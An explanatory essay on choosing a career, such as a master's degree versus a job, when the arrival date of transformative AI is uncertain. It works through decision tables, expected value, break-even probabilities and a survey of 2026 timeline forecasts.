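# Choosing a career when the arrival of advanced AI is uncertain: decision tables and their limits

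## Why would the arrival date of AI matter to a career choice?

Career planning under uncertain AI timelines means choosing between jobs, degrees and other paths without knowing how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world. A typical case is a student in her last year of college who has been offered a place on a two-year master's programme in public policy and an entry-level policy job that starts in the summer. She thinks AI could transform the economy and politics within a few years, though it might also take a few decades. If it takes decades, she can judge the master's as people have long judged such investments, but if it takes three years, she will have only one year after graduating to use what she learned before the transformation.

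She cannot find out which it will be before the offers expire. Some people in her position make a table with careers in the rows, possible arrival dates in the columns, and a number in each cell for how well that career would turn out. They then assign each column a probability and do a few multiplications. The arithmetic is easy, but it is much harder to judge whether the numbers deserve any trust, and arguing about that requires some vocabulary.

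### Study costs years now and pays later

The two years would give the student *career capital*, meaning skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more effective or better paid. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, divides it into five parts in the organisation's *How to get good at something useful* (2026): skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and "runway", the length of time a person could live comfortably with no income.

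Most career capital pays off only through later work, so the EA Forum's *Career capital* entry describes its value as roughly proportional to the years of career that remain. Someone who learns public speaking at 22 can give talks for decades longer than someone who learns it a year before retiring.

Todd gives a rough calculation for a short horizon. Suppose a person has five useful years left and can spend one on training that raises output by 30% in the other four. Four years at 1.3 times normal output equal 5.2 normal years, compared with 5 for starting at once, so the training is just about worth it. More generally, with *H* years left and *d* of them spent studying, studying increases total output if it raises yearly output by more than *d*/(*H* − *d*). For a two-year master's, the boost has to exceed 7% with a thirty-year horizon, 25% with ten years and 67% with five. With three years,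 the student would have to more than triple her output in the one remaining year.

This sum leaves out a good deal. It treats study as producing nothing, although doctoral students do research, and it treats every year of work before the horizon as equally valuable and every year after it as worthless. Still, it shows that a change in timing matters much more when the horizon is short. Moving the horizon from thirty years to twenty raises the required boost from 7% to 11%, which would rarely change anyone's mind, while moving it from five years to three raises the boost from 67% to 200%.

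Some evidence suggests that people train less when they expect to have less time to use their training. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied families with Huntington disease, an inherited disorder of the nervous system that shortens life. They compared people who started with the same risk of the disease but differed in whether they had the mutation that causes it. Those with the mutation completed less education and less job training, and a 1% shorter life expectancy went with about 1% less college attendance.

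That finding describes what people do, which doesn't settle what they should do. The parallel with AI is also loose, because an early death ends every return on a degree, while a graduate who lives through the arrival of advanced AI may still have a job, or at least a use for what she knows.

### What counts as arrival

A person's *AI timelines* are a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. The level has to be stated because people use different ones. Some forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can do, and others forecast superintelligence, which goes well beyond that.

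The most useful term for career planning is probably *transformative AI*, which is defined by AI's effect on the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, defined it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept taking this to mean a smaller change, which Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed partly on loose talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and on those measures the original industrial revolution was a far larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars.

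In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives examples of when AI would count as transformative: when it could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, when it had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or when it had doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because people will usually want their plans to produce results before AI reaches it, and plans that mature afterwards will probably face heavy disruption.

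These definitions pick out different events. Technological progress could double in speed while most people still had jobs, so two people who both say "ten years" may be dating different things. The thresholds are also vague. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud, but once the mist thickens around them, they will struggle to name the moment they entered it. A student making a five-year plan can live with this vagueness as long as she uses one definition throughout. The *arrival* is the date at which transformative AI exists under her chosen definition.

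People often summarize their timelines as a *median*, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have arrived. A median is easy to mistake for a prediction of when AI will arrive. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, gave an example from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for AGI was then July 2027. The same forecasters gave AGI only a 7% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 41% chance of arriving after January 2029.

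Two people can share a median date for AI's arrival and still face very different choices, because their *distributions*, the probabilities they give to each possible date, can differ. If both medians are ten years away, one person might be almost sure AI will arrive in nine to eleven years, while the other puts 30% on the next three years, 30% on dates more than thirty years off, and the rest in between. A two-year degree would leave the first person about eight years to use it before AI arrives. For the second, there is a 30% chance that it leaves one year or less and a 30% chance that it leaves most of a working life.

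The blog post *Timelines to what?* works through a choice very like the student's. The master's degree runs from January 2027 to December 2028 and makes its holder 40% more effective in each later year. The median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033. Going straight to work gives seven years of work before the median. Studying first gives five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is also worth seven. The two options tie only because the calculation uses a single date. With a distribution of dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead. Differences this small are common in career tables, and a shortcut such as using the median can easily change which option comes out ahead.

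### The parts of a decision table

Decision tables come from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Their parts are easiest to see in a low-stakes example, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in which a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
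| Take the umbrella | 5 (dry, but carrying it) | 5 (dry, but carrying it) |
| Leave it at home | 0 (wet) | 10 (dry and unburdened) |

Each row is an *option*, something the walker can do. Each column is a *scenario*, a way the world might turn out that the walker doesn't control. The scenarios have to cover every possibility exactly once, so that their probabilities add up to 1. The number in each cell is the *payoff*, a measure of how good that option would be in that scenario. A *probability* here is usually a degree of belief, so a 0.6 probability of rain is how confident the walker is that it will rain.

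The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its scenario. Taking the umbrella gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the chance of rain were below one half and the payoffs stayed the same, leaving it would have the higher expected value.

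In a career table, the options are paths such as "master's" or "job", and the scenarios are ranges of arrival dates. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd outlined three such scenarios, from a couple of years to a few decades.

Payoffs need care because the advice depends on the size of the gaps between them as well as their order. The walker might keep the same ranking but assign 8 to staying dry without the umbrella, 4 to carrying it and 2 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice flips even though the chance of rain is the same. The gap between carrying the umbrella and getting wet is now half the gap between carrying it and staying dry without it, whereas the two gaps were equal in the original table.

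So the student has to say how much she would prefer to have the master's if AI comes late, compared with how much she would regret it if AI came early. Knowing only that she would prefer it isn't enough. The units don't matter, because multiplying every payoff by ten, or adding a hundred to each, doesn't change the advice.

A walker deciding whether to prepare for rain can estimate its likelihood from long weather records, and has probably been wet before. Someone choosing a career has no such record for the arrival of transformative AI, and she can't ask anyone who has lived through it what a policy degree was worth afterwards.

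### What the payoffs measure

A person using expected value theory has to decide what she is measuring, and it need not be her own benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, and the payoffs will reflect that. People who consider AI timelines in a career choice tend to have one of three aims, or a mixture, and the aim can completely change the value in a cell of the decision table, such as the cell for "master's" if AI arrives in three years.

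If the student wants to affect how the world handles AI, the value in that cell is close to zero. She will have spent two of the three years in class, and many of the decisions she hoped to influence may already have been made. Ord lists completing a PhD, founding a research field and writing a book among the projects that can be very valuable, but only after a number of years. Todd adds that the most important moments may be when governments sign key treaties or companies deploy very advanced systems. If so, a person needs to be in a good position when those moments come, and can fail at that by starting in too junior a role as well as by starting too late.

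The arrival date matters differently for income and security. A computer science student wrote to 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* (2025) after hearing that AGI would automate basically all jobs, or kill everyone, within three years. The student asked whether any entry-level jobs would be left by graduation a year later, and whether to stop building a résumé and coast. For someone with that worry, the relevant threshold may be the automation of junior programming, which could come well before anything Ord would call transformative. The payoffs also continue after arrival, because people will still have rent to pay. The worry has spread well beyond AI forums. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes people leaving office work for teaching, health care and the trades, sometimes making sacrifices to do so.

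Another aim is satisfaction. Two years of study that the student enjoys are worth having whether or not AI arrives the year after, so the payoff in this cell could be as high as any in its row. Satisfaction also affects the other aims. A commenter on *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a 2026 post by a university freshman, objected that the post's calculation left out the human side. In the commenter's experience, people who had real impact felt drawn to their field and had not picked it as the optimal fit. This is one person's impression, and people who succeed may come to love their field because they succeeded. But if the commenter is even partly right, a payoff for effect on the world will be too high if it ignores whether the person likes the work.

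Most people want several things from a career, such as influence and a secure income, and putting a single number in each cell forces them to decide how much influence a secure income is worth. There may be no correct answer, and a person can hide this difficulty from herself by writing down a figure that feels about right. Filling in a separate table for each aim takes longer, but it at least shows her whether her aims favor different careers.

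### Where the question came from

In 2021, a master's student in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam posted an early and clear version of the question, *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, on LessWrong, a forum where people had long discussed the risks of advanced AI. The student had a year left and had planned to do a PhD on a topic relevant to AI safety, then become a research scientist. Recent progress had since moved the student's estimate to even odds of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years. Engineering now looked attractive because it seemed to need much less preparation than the four or five years of a PhD.

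The student thought the answer depended on three things. The first was *personal fit*, meaning how well the person choosing would do as an engineer or as a researcher. The second was how useful an additional engineer would be, compared with an additional researcher, in the years just before human-level AI. The third was how valuable an engineer would be in a year, compared with a researcher in five or six years. The student separated the last two because either kind of work might become more or less important once human-level AI was clearly approaching.

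The student's reasoning already contains most of a decision table: two options, a sense that their payoffs depend on the date, and a downside to delay. It lacks a probability distribution over arrival dates. Even odds within 15 years is a median, which doesn't give the chance that AI arrives before the PhD is finished. If the student had spread that 50% evenly over the 15 years, the chance of arrival within six years would have been 20%, leaving an 80% chance of finishing in time. Concentrating that 50% in the early years would have made the PhD look much worse without changing the median.

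Many forecasts are now far shorter. Ord, citing an essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, observes that the timelines people now call long would have been considered short before ChatGPT. The Amsterdam student could fit a PhD fairly comfortably into 15 years, but many current median forecasts leave much less room for one. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* was written by a freshman who was picking electives while wondering whether superintelligence would arrive before graduation. The freshman went a step further than the Amsterdam student, reducing the choice to a table of two paths and two timelines, putting a number in all four cells, and inviting readers to find the mistake.

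## How is a table of careers and arrival dates built?

The freshman's table has two rows. The first is to train full-time in machine learning and get into technical AI research as fast as possible. The second is to stay in school, build foundations and perhaps help the research field grow. The columns are short and medium timelines. This small table is enough to show the whole method, including the judgements a person has to make before calculating anything.

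### Choosing the rows and columns

The rows have to exclude one another. The student with the master's offer might list "master's" and "job", then realise that she could take the master's part-time while working, which is a third row because choosing it means turning down the other two as they stand. The freshman admitted that real career choices aren't binary but kept two rows for simplicity. Nobody can list every option, but one left out of the table can't rank first, so looking for more rows is a worthwhile first step. It also helps to make each row specific, because "a master's" could mean a funded place at a well-connected school or an expensive one at a school employers haven't heard of, and no single row of payoffs fits both.

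Scenarios in a career table can easily break the rules. "Within five years" and "within ten years" overlap, so an arrival in year three would count twice. "Before I finish my degree" depends on the person's choice, since in one row she never starts a degree. A fixed date such as "before 2029" avoids this second problem because it means the same thing in every row.

The freshman's columns, "short" and "medium", omit the possibility that AI arrives in forty years or never, yet giving each column a probability of one half leaves no probability for those cases. The table only works if "medium" means any later date, including never, so "soon" and "later" would be better labels. The three scenarios that Todd gave Qureshi allow for the late cases, because the last is a plateau in AI progress that lasts for decades.

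The boundaries between columns should fall where the payoffs change. If the student used one column for the next ten years, no single payoff for the master's could describe both an arrival during her first term and an arrival seven years after she graduated.

Even a careful table leaves out most of what could affect the choice. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a table for choosing between living on a boat for a year and staying at home, with one column for if the boat is seaworthy and one for if it isn't. She calls that table "hopelessly underspecified", because she would also care about having enough money for the year. She cites a test from the philosopher James Joyce, on which it is rational to use a small table if one has good reason to think that the full one would give the same answer. The student could apply this test to the risk of a recession. If a recession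 would hurt her about equally whichever option she chose, she can leave it out, but if it would eliminate entry-level policy jobs and not affect her in school, the table needs separate columns for it.

### Filling in the numbers

People often state their timelines cumulatively, for example as a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2029 and a 50% chance by the end of 2035. The student would subtract to get the column probabilities, which are 20% for the years through 2029, 30% for 2030 to 2035, and 50% for anything later. In the Forethought essay, Ord used US presidential terms to divide up a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. As it stood when Ord wrote, the forecast put 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on anything later.

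The payoffs need a common unit. The freshman used "units of impact" without saying how much one unit was. A person can define the unit by picking a familiar quantity, such as what a year of ordinary entry-level policy work achieves, and calling it 1. A payoff of 50 then means that an option would achieve as much as fifty of those years, which is easier to dispute than 50 undefined units.

Each payoff assumes that its scenario has come true. In the "later" column, the student should give the master's its full value for a late arrival, without marking it down because AI might come early. The column probabilities already account for that risk, so marking down the payoff would count it twice. Other uncertainties belong in the cell. If the master's would be worth 40 when she finishes it and 4 when she drops out, and she puts the chance of dropping out at one in four, the cell should contain 0.75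 × 40 + 0.25 × 4 = 31.

The freshman gave reasons for most of the cells. If AI comes soon, someone who starts now is a beginner among more experienced people but still contributes something, and gets 5. Someone who studies first gets 0, because everything changes before their studies become useful. If AI comes later, someone who started now has used up their savings without building deep foundations and gets 2, while someone who studied first gets 50. The freshman said all four numbers were made up and that readers should replace them with their own.

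| | AI soon (probability 0.5) | AI later (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Study first | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Starting now is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, and studying first is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25. Studying first is worth about seven times as much, even though the two scenarios are equally likely, because the options differ by 48 in the "later" column and by only 5 in the other.

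### Finding the break-even values

The factor of seven depends on four invented payoffs and a guess about the date, so it is less decisive than it sounds. The next step is to work out how far each number would have to move to change the answer. The *break-even value* of a probability or payoff is the value at which two options have equal expected value.

If *p* is the probability that AI comes soon, starting now is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and studying first is worth 50(1 − *p*). The two are equal when 5*p* = 48(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 48/53, or about 91%. Below that, studying first is worth more. At 80%, for example, it is worth 10, compared with 4.4 for starting now.

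Only the differences within each column matter here. Starting now is better by 5 if AI comes soon, studying first is better by 48 if it comes later, and the break-even probability is 48/(48 + 5). A person who finds it hard to assign four payoffs can therefore estimate just two losses: what she would lose by studying if AI came soon, and what she would lose by not studying if it came later. In this example, the second loss is almost ten times as large as the first.

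The freshman found the 91% reassuring because people should be wary of being that confident about anything so uncertain. That is a fair point about the probability, but the payoffs have break-even values too, and some are closer to the numbers in the table. At even odds, studying first wins as long as its payoff in the "later" column is above 7. If the chance of early arrival is 80%, that payoff has to be above 22, so someone who thought 80% was about right and had written 20 instead of 50 should start now. How far anyone can trust these payoffs is a separate problem, but the break-even value makes the question easier, because the student may have no idea whether 50 is right and still be fairly sure that the payoff is more than 7.

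British civil servants do the same calculation when they appraise public spending, and call the result a switching value. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project called Willow, which has benefits of £3.54 million, running costs of £958,000 and a planned initial investment of £2 million. Willow would break even if the investment rose to £2.582 million, 29% more than planned. Planners can find this figure by solving an equation, as above, or by trying different numbers in a spreadsheet until the net value reaches zero. Trial and error is probably easier for a career table with five rows and six columns.

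### One plan for each date

One way to handle more than two scenarios is to make a separate plan for each and then choose among the plans. Ryan Kidd, who advises people trying to enter AI safety research, described a procedure of this kind in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023). In mathematics, "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value, and the "~" means "roughly". Kidd worried about newcomers who became convinced that advanced AI would arrive soon and gave up everything else for research that might produce results quickly, without the experience to contribute much to it.

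Kidd asks these people to write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and what they would do if they were certain of each date. They then estimate how much each of the three plans would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, multiply that by the probability they gave the matching date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

One commenter, who expected AGI within five years, thought the dates would mislead people and proposed 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd answered that the original dates were a good default spread given opinion in the community, and that anyone was free to choose others. The year 2027 was four years away then and is now weeks away, so someone using the procedure today would need new dates. Each date also has to stand for a range of years, or the table won't cover an arrival in 2036.

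Imagining that the arrival date is certain is a good way to find options. Someone who asks what she would do if AI were sure to come in 2032 may think of a path she would otherwise have missed. But the weighting can go wrong. Taken literally, the procedure counts each plan only in the scenario it was designed for, and leaves out what the plan would achieve if AI came at another time. An invented example shows how much this can matter.

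| | 2027 (0.3) | 2032 (0.4) | 2042 (0.3) | Score in its own scenario only | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for 2027 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Plan for 2032 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Plan for 2042 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The literal procedure picks the plan for 2042 because its score, 0.3 × 14 = 4.2, is the highest of the three, but that plan has the lowest expected value. The plan for 2027 has the highest expected value because it still does reasonably well if AI arrives late, and the literal procedure leaves out those payoffs.

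The shortcut causes little error when a plan achieves almost nothing outside the scenario it is meant for. This is roughly true of the freshman's two-by-two table, where the shortcut would ignore only the payoff of 2 for starting now if AI comes later. Leaving it out moves the break-even probability from 48/53 to 50/55, both of which round to 91%.

Kidd did see that plans can overlap. Kidd suggests that risk-averse people might blend their plans or choose one that achieves something in all three scenarios, and notes that some research aimed at short timelines may prepare a person for longer-term research. People who only want the highest expected value should also count this overlap, because the two 6s in the top row of the table add 4.2 to the plan's expected value.

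In practice, a lot depends on how well work aimed at one date carries over to another. In a reply on the EA Forum's copy of the Forethought essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and thought transfer in the other direction looked worse. If Greenblatt is right, the literal procedure will tend to undervalue plans for early dates. The freshman assumed nearly the opposite, that a person who rushes in now will have little to show for it if AI is late. Most of the gap between 2 and 50 comes from that assumption, which a person could check by asking people who started early.

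Another commenter on Kidd's post imagined someone who would have eight times as much impact if timelines were long, but who thinks short timelines are seven times as likely. Following the procedure, this person would work as if timelines were long while believing they are probably short. The commenter thought this could create enough cognitive dissonance to be counterproductive. I am just as concerned about the numbers, since the difference between eight and seven is far smaller than the likely error in either estimate.

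### From columns to a curve

Each column gives a career the same payoff whether AI arrives in the column's first month or its last. Narrower columns reduce this problem, and with one column for every month the probabilities begin to form a smooth curve. But the table then has hundreds of payoffs, too many to fill in by hand, so a formula has to supply them.

The simplest formula counts years of useful work. Let *T* be the number of years until AI arrives, *H* the number of years the person would otherwise go on working, *d* the number of years she would spend studying, and *g* her yearly output after studying as a multiple of what it would have been without it. If she starts now, she works until AI arrives or her career ends, whichever comes first, which gives min(*T*, *H*) years. If she studies first, she loses *d* of those years, or all of them if AI arrives while she is still in class,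 and each year that remains counts *g* times. Studying first wins if

*g* × E[max(min(*T*, *H*) − *d*, 0)] > E[min(*T*, *H*)],

where E stands for the average over all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities.

Medical statisticians use the same average to compare treatments. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the mean survival time up to a chosen horizon, and note that it equals the area under the survival curve up to that point. In a career calculation, the arrival of AI takes the place of the patient's death, and the survival curve gives the probability that AI has not yet arrived by each date. On a spreadsheet, the student can add up that probability for each year until the end of her career, which gives her expected useful years if she starts now. Leaving out the first *d* years gives her expected useful years if she studies first.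 The boost she needs from studying is the total for the years she left out, divided by the total for the years that remain.

If AI is certain not to arrive before her career ends, the formula reduces to *d*/(*H* − *d*), the same rule that gave a required boost of 7% for a two-year master's with a thirty-year horizon.

The two people described earlier share a median of ten years, and the first is almost sure of a date close to it. Suppose the second puts 30% on the next three years, 20% on years three to ten, 20% on years ten to thirty, and 30% on later dates, with the probability spread evenly within each range up to year thirty. Both could work for thirty years and are considering a two-year degree.

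| | Almost sure of about ten years | Spread over decades |
|---|---|---|
| Expected useful years, starting now | 10 | 14.75 |
| Expected useful years, studying first | 8 | 12.95 |
| Boost needed for the degree to win | 25% | 14% |

The person with the spread-out distribution needs a smaller gain from the degree, even though she has a 20% chance of seeing AI arrive before she graduates. Her 30% chance of a full career adds enough useful years that two years of study take up a smaller share of the total. If we had used only the median, we would have calculated that both people needed a 25% gain.

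The result is sensitive to *H*. If both people planned to stop working in ten years, the required boost would hardly change for the first, at 26%, but would rise from 14% to 36% for the second. The late arrivals that favored studying would no longer give her any extra years of work. So two people with the same timelines can reasonably choose differently because one is 22 and the other is 55.

Like the simpler sum for a fixed horizon, the formula assumes that study produces nothing and that nothing a person does after AGI arrives has value. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, Lawsen doubts both assumptions and thinks a PhD is usually closer to a junior research job than to several more years of school. Work done after AGI probably has some value, especially under the definitions of AGI that forecasting sites use.

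Both assumptions are easy to relax. If a year of study produces half as much as a year of work, the required boost halves, from 14% to 7% for the person with the spread-out distribution. Counting some of the work done after AI arrives also lowers the required boost, from 14% towards the 7% she would need if AI made no difference to her career.

The formula also treats every year before arrival as equally valuable, although work in some years or scenarios may have much more *leverage* (the same effort makes more difference). It also treats the output of a person who starts now as the same every year. Lawsen pointed out in a reply to a commenter that a PhD mostly replaces a person's most junior years of work, which are likely to be her least productive, so the formula may overstate what she gives up by doing one.

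### When the payoff comes all at once

The calculation is much shorter for projects that produce most of their value at a single point in time. In the Forethought essay, Ord applies it to writing a book. After publishing *The Precipice*, about the largest risks to humanity, Ord came to believe there wasn't enough time to write another book. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including planning, the book deal, writing, the publisher's schedule and at least another year for the ideas to spread. But Ord gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk.

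The missing 20% is the *delay discount*, the share of an option's value lost because AI may arrive before the option pays off. To beat an alternative that pays off immediately, the book has to be more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as valuable. That isn't very demanding, since Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once AI timelines are considered. This guess also allows for the possibility that work is worth more now, while fewer people are doing it.

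Lawsen's calculation for a six-year PhD gives a much larger discount. The Metaculus forecasters put 41% on AGI arriving after January 2029 and 9% on the forecasting question having already resolved. Excluding that 9%, the chance in early 2023 that AGI was more than six years away was 41/91, or 45%. On those numbers, a six-year delay loses 55% of a career's value, so the PhD has to make the person a little more than twice as effective to be worth it. Lawsen warned against taking the forecasts at face value.

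The book method can give the wrong discount for a career. The person who is almost sure AI will arrive in nine to eleven years has no chance of being overtaken during a two-year degree, so the book method gives a discount of zero, but the degree uses up two of her ten useful years, or 20%. For the person with the spread-out distribution, the book method gives 20% and counting useful years gives 12%. The two methods agree exactly only if the chance of arrival is the same every year and the career has no fixed end. Lawsen's 55% is probably somewhat too high for someone with a long career ahead, because the same forecasters gave an 11% chance to dates after 2050, and in those cases a six-year delay would use up only a modest share of the working years before AGI.

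## Which probabilities should go into the table?

Lawsen's 55% came from Metaculus forecasts made in early 2023. Someone filling in a table today will find newer forecasts with central dates ranging from next year to 2038, and several forecasters changed their dates sharply in November 2026.

### Where the forecasts stand

One of the shortest timelines comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They assume nobody deliberately slows development by much.

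In the spring, Ryan Greenblatt put the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 26%, up from an earlier estimate of around 15%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Full automation here means that firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%.

Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. He gives a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He also showed that over five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about 5, though the spread of possible dates remained very wide.

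Some well-publicised forecasts give a date but no probability, so a decision table can't use them until someone assigns one. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The AI company Anthropic had predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Greenblatt noted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that some of the company's statements sounded like a probability above 50% and others didn't.

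| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Greenblatt (Redwood Research) | Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo (Forethought) | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28% by January 2029, median 2030 |
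| Ord (Forethought) | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |

### Why an average would mislead

The rows shouldn't be averaged because they describe different events. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything also beats them at AI research, so it can't be more likely to arrive by a given date than AI that automates AI research. Lifland and colleagues must therefore think research automation before 2028 is at least as likely as their 35–65%. Greenblatt gave it 26%, with a deadline one year later. They therefore disagree by more than the difference between the two published figures, although Greenblatt's figure is older and may have changed.

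In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates several things people might be timing, including the development of a system with certain abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The policy student probably cares most about the last, since her work has to come before it. Someone worried about a salary will care more about the economic effects, which could lag well behind the technology.

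Converting a forecast of one event into a forecast of another takes more than adding a few years. Greenblatt's median for a somewhat weaker form of research automation is early 2031, and the median for AI that beats top experts at everything is about 3.5 years later. But if the first milestone comes before 2035, Greenblatt expects a gap of only about 1.75 years. The medians are further apart because each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances accumulate. The gap is also likely to be shorter if the first milestone comes early. A student who expects research automation in 2028 and adds 3.5 years would overestimate how long she has until the second milestone.

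The forecasts also rest on different assumptions about politics. Greenblatt's mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI, though they include ordinary regulation. Averaging them with a forecast that allows for a slowdown would give a number that estimates neither the probability without such action nor the overall probability.

### Broad distributions and the case for early dates

Ord argues that almost everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of years. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and they come from different fields, so no one person is well placed to judge all their arguments. Someone who puts nearly all her probability on a narrow range of years has to assume that the people who disagree with her almost never see things more clearly than she does. If they are as well informed as she is, they should see things more clearly about half the time.

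Ord adds that even people known for short timelines have wide distributions. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for advanced AI to arrive, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would arrive, and thinks this is a fairly good summary.

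The first argument is strongest when everyone has seen the same evidence and still disagrees, so new evidence can weaken it for a while. The second weakens if the forecasters themselves become less uncertain. Both points matter now because Ord wrote before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had unusual access to Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of this acceleration.

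Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of AI progress requires a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. Progress also depends on the computing power used to train models, so research has to more than double in speed, perhaps increasing by a factor of two to three. Research depends on both people's time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in people's work has to be the square of the speed-up in research, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out faster, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. If better AI keeps making research faster, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

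Lifland and colleagues had good reason to change their minds. They estimate that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. But a surprise of that size also suggests that the model was wrong, and they could not draw strong conclusions about why. They based their new forecast partly on the same model, using only the runs that match METR's estimates, and partly on simpler extrapolations. Most of these put the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

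Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings and then had second thoughts. One objection is that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where progress may depend on collecting new data. Tadepalli also questions the staff reports, calculating that if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, in which case AI would account for less of the acceleration.

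Outsiders can't settle which probabilities to use, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

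It seems reasonable to move a good deal of probability to the next few years and still keep a long tail of later dates. Kokotajlo did both, putting 63% on the current and next presidential terms and more than 10% beyond 2050. The tail matters in a career table because even a modest chance of a full-length career can be enough to make a degree worthwhile. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a plan is bad if it needs AI to arrive after 2027 or if it fails when AI takes longer.

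### How far to defer

The student has no forecasting model of her own, so she must rely on other people's. She can choose among them by checking whose past forecasts were accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen.

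Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In late 2024, over a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, and their median date was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd expected faster progress than most, but forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

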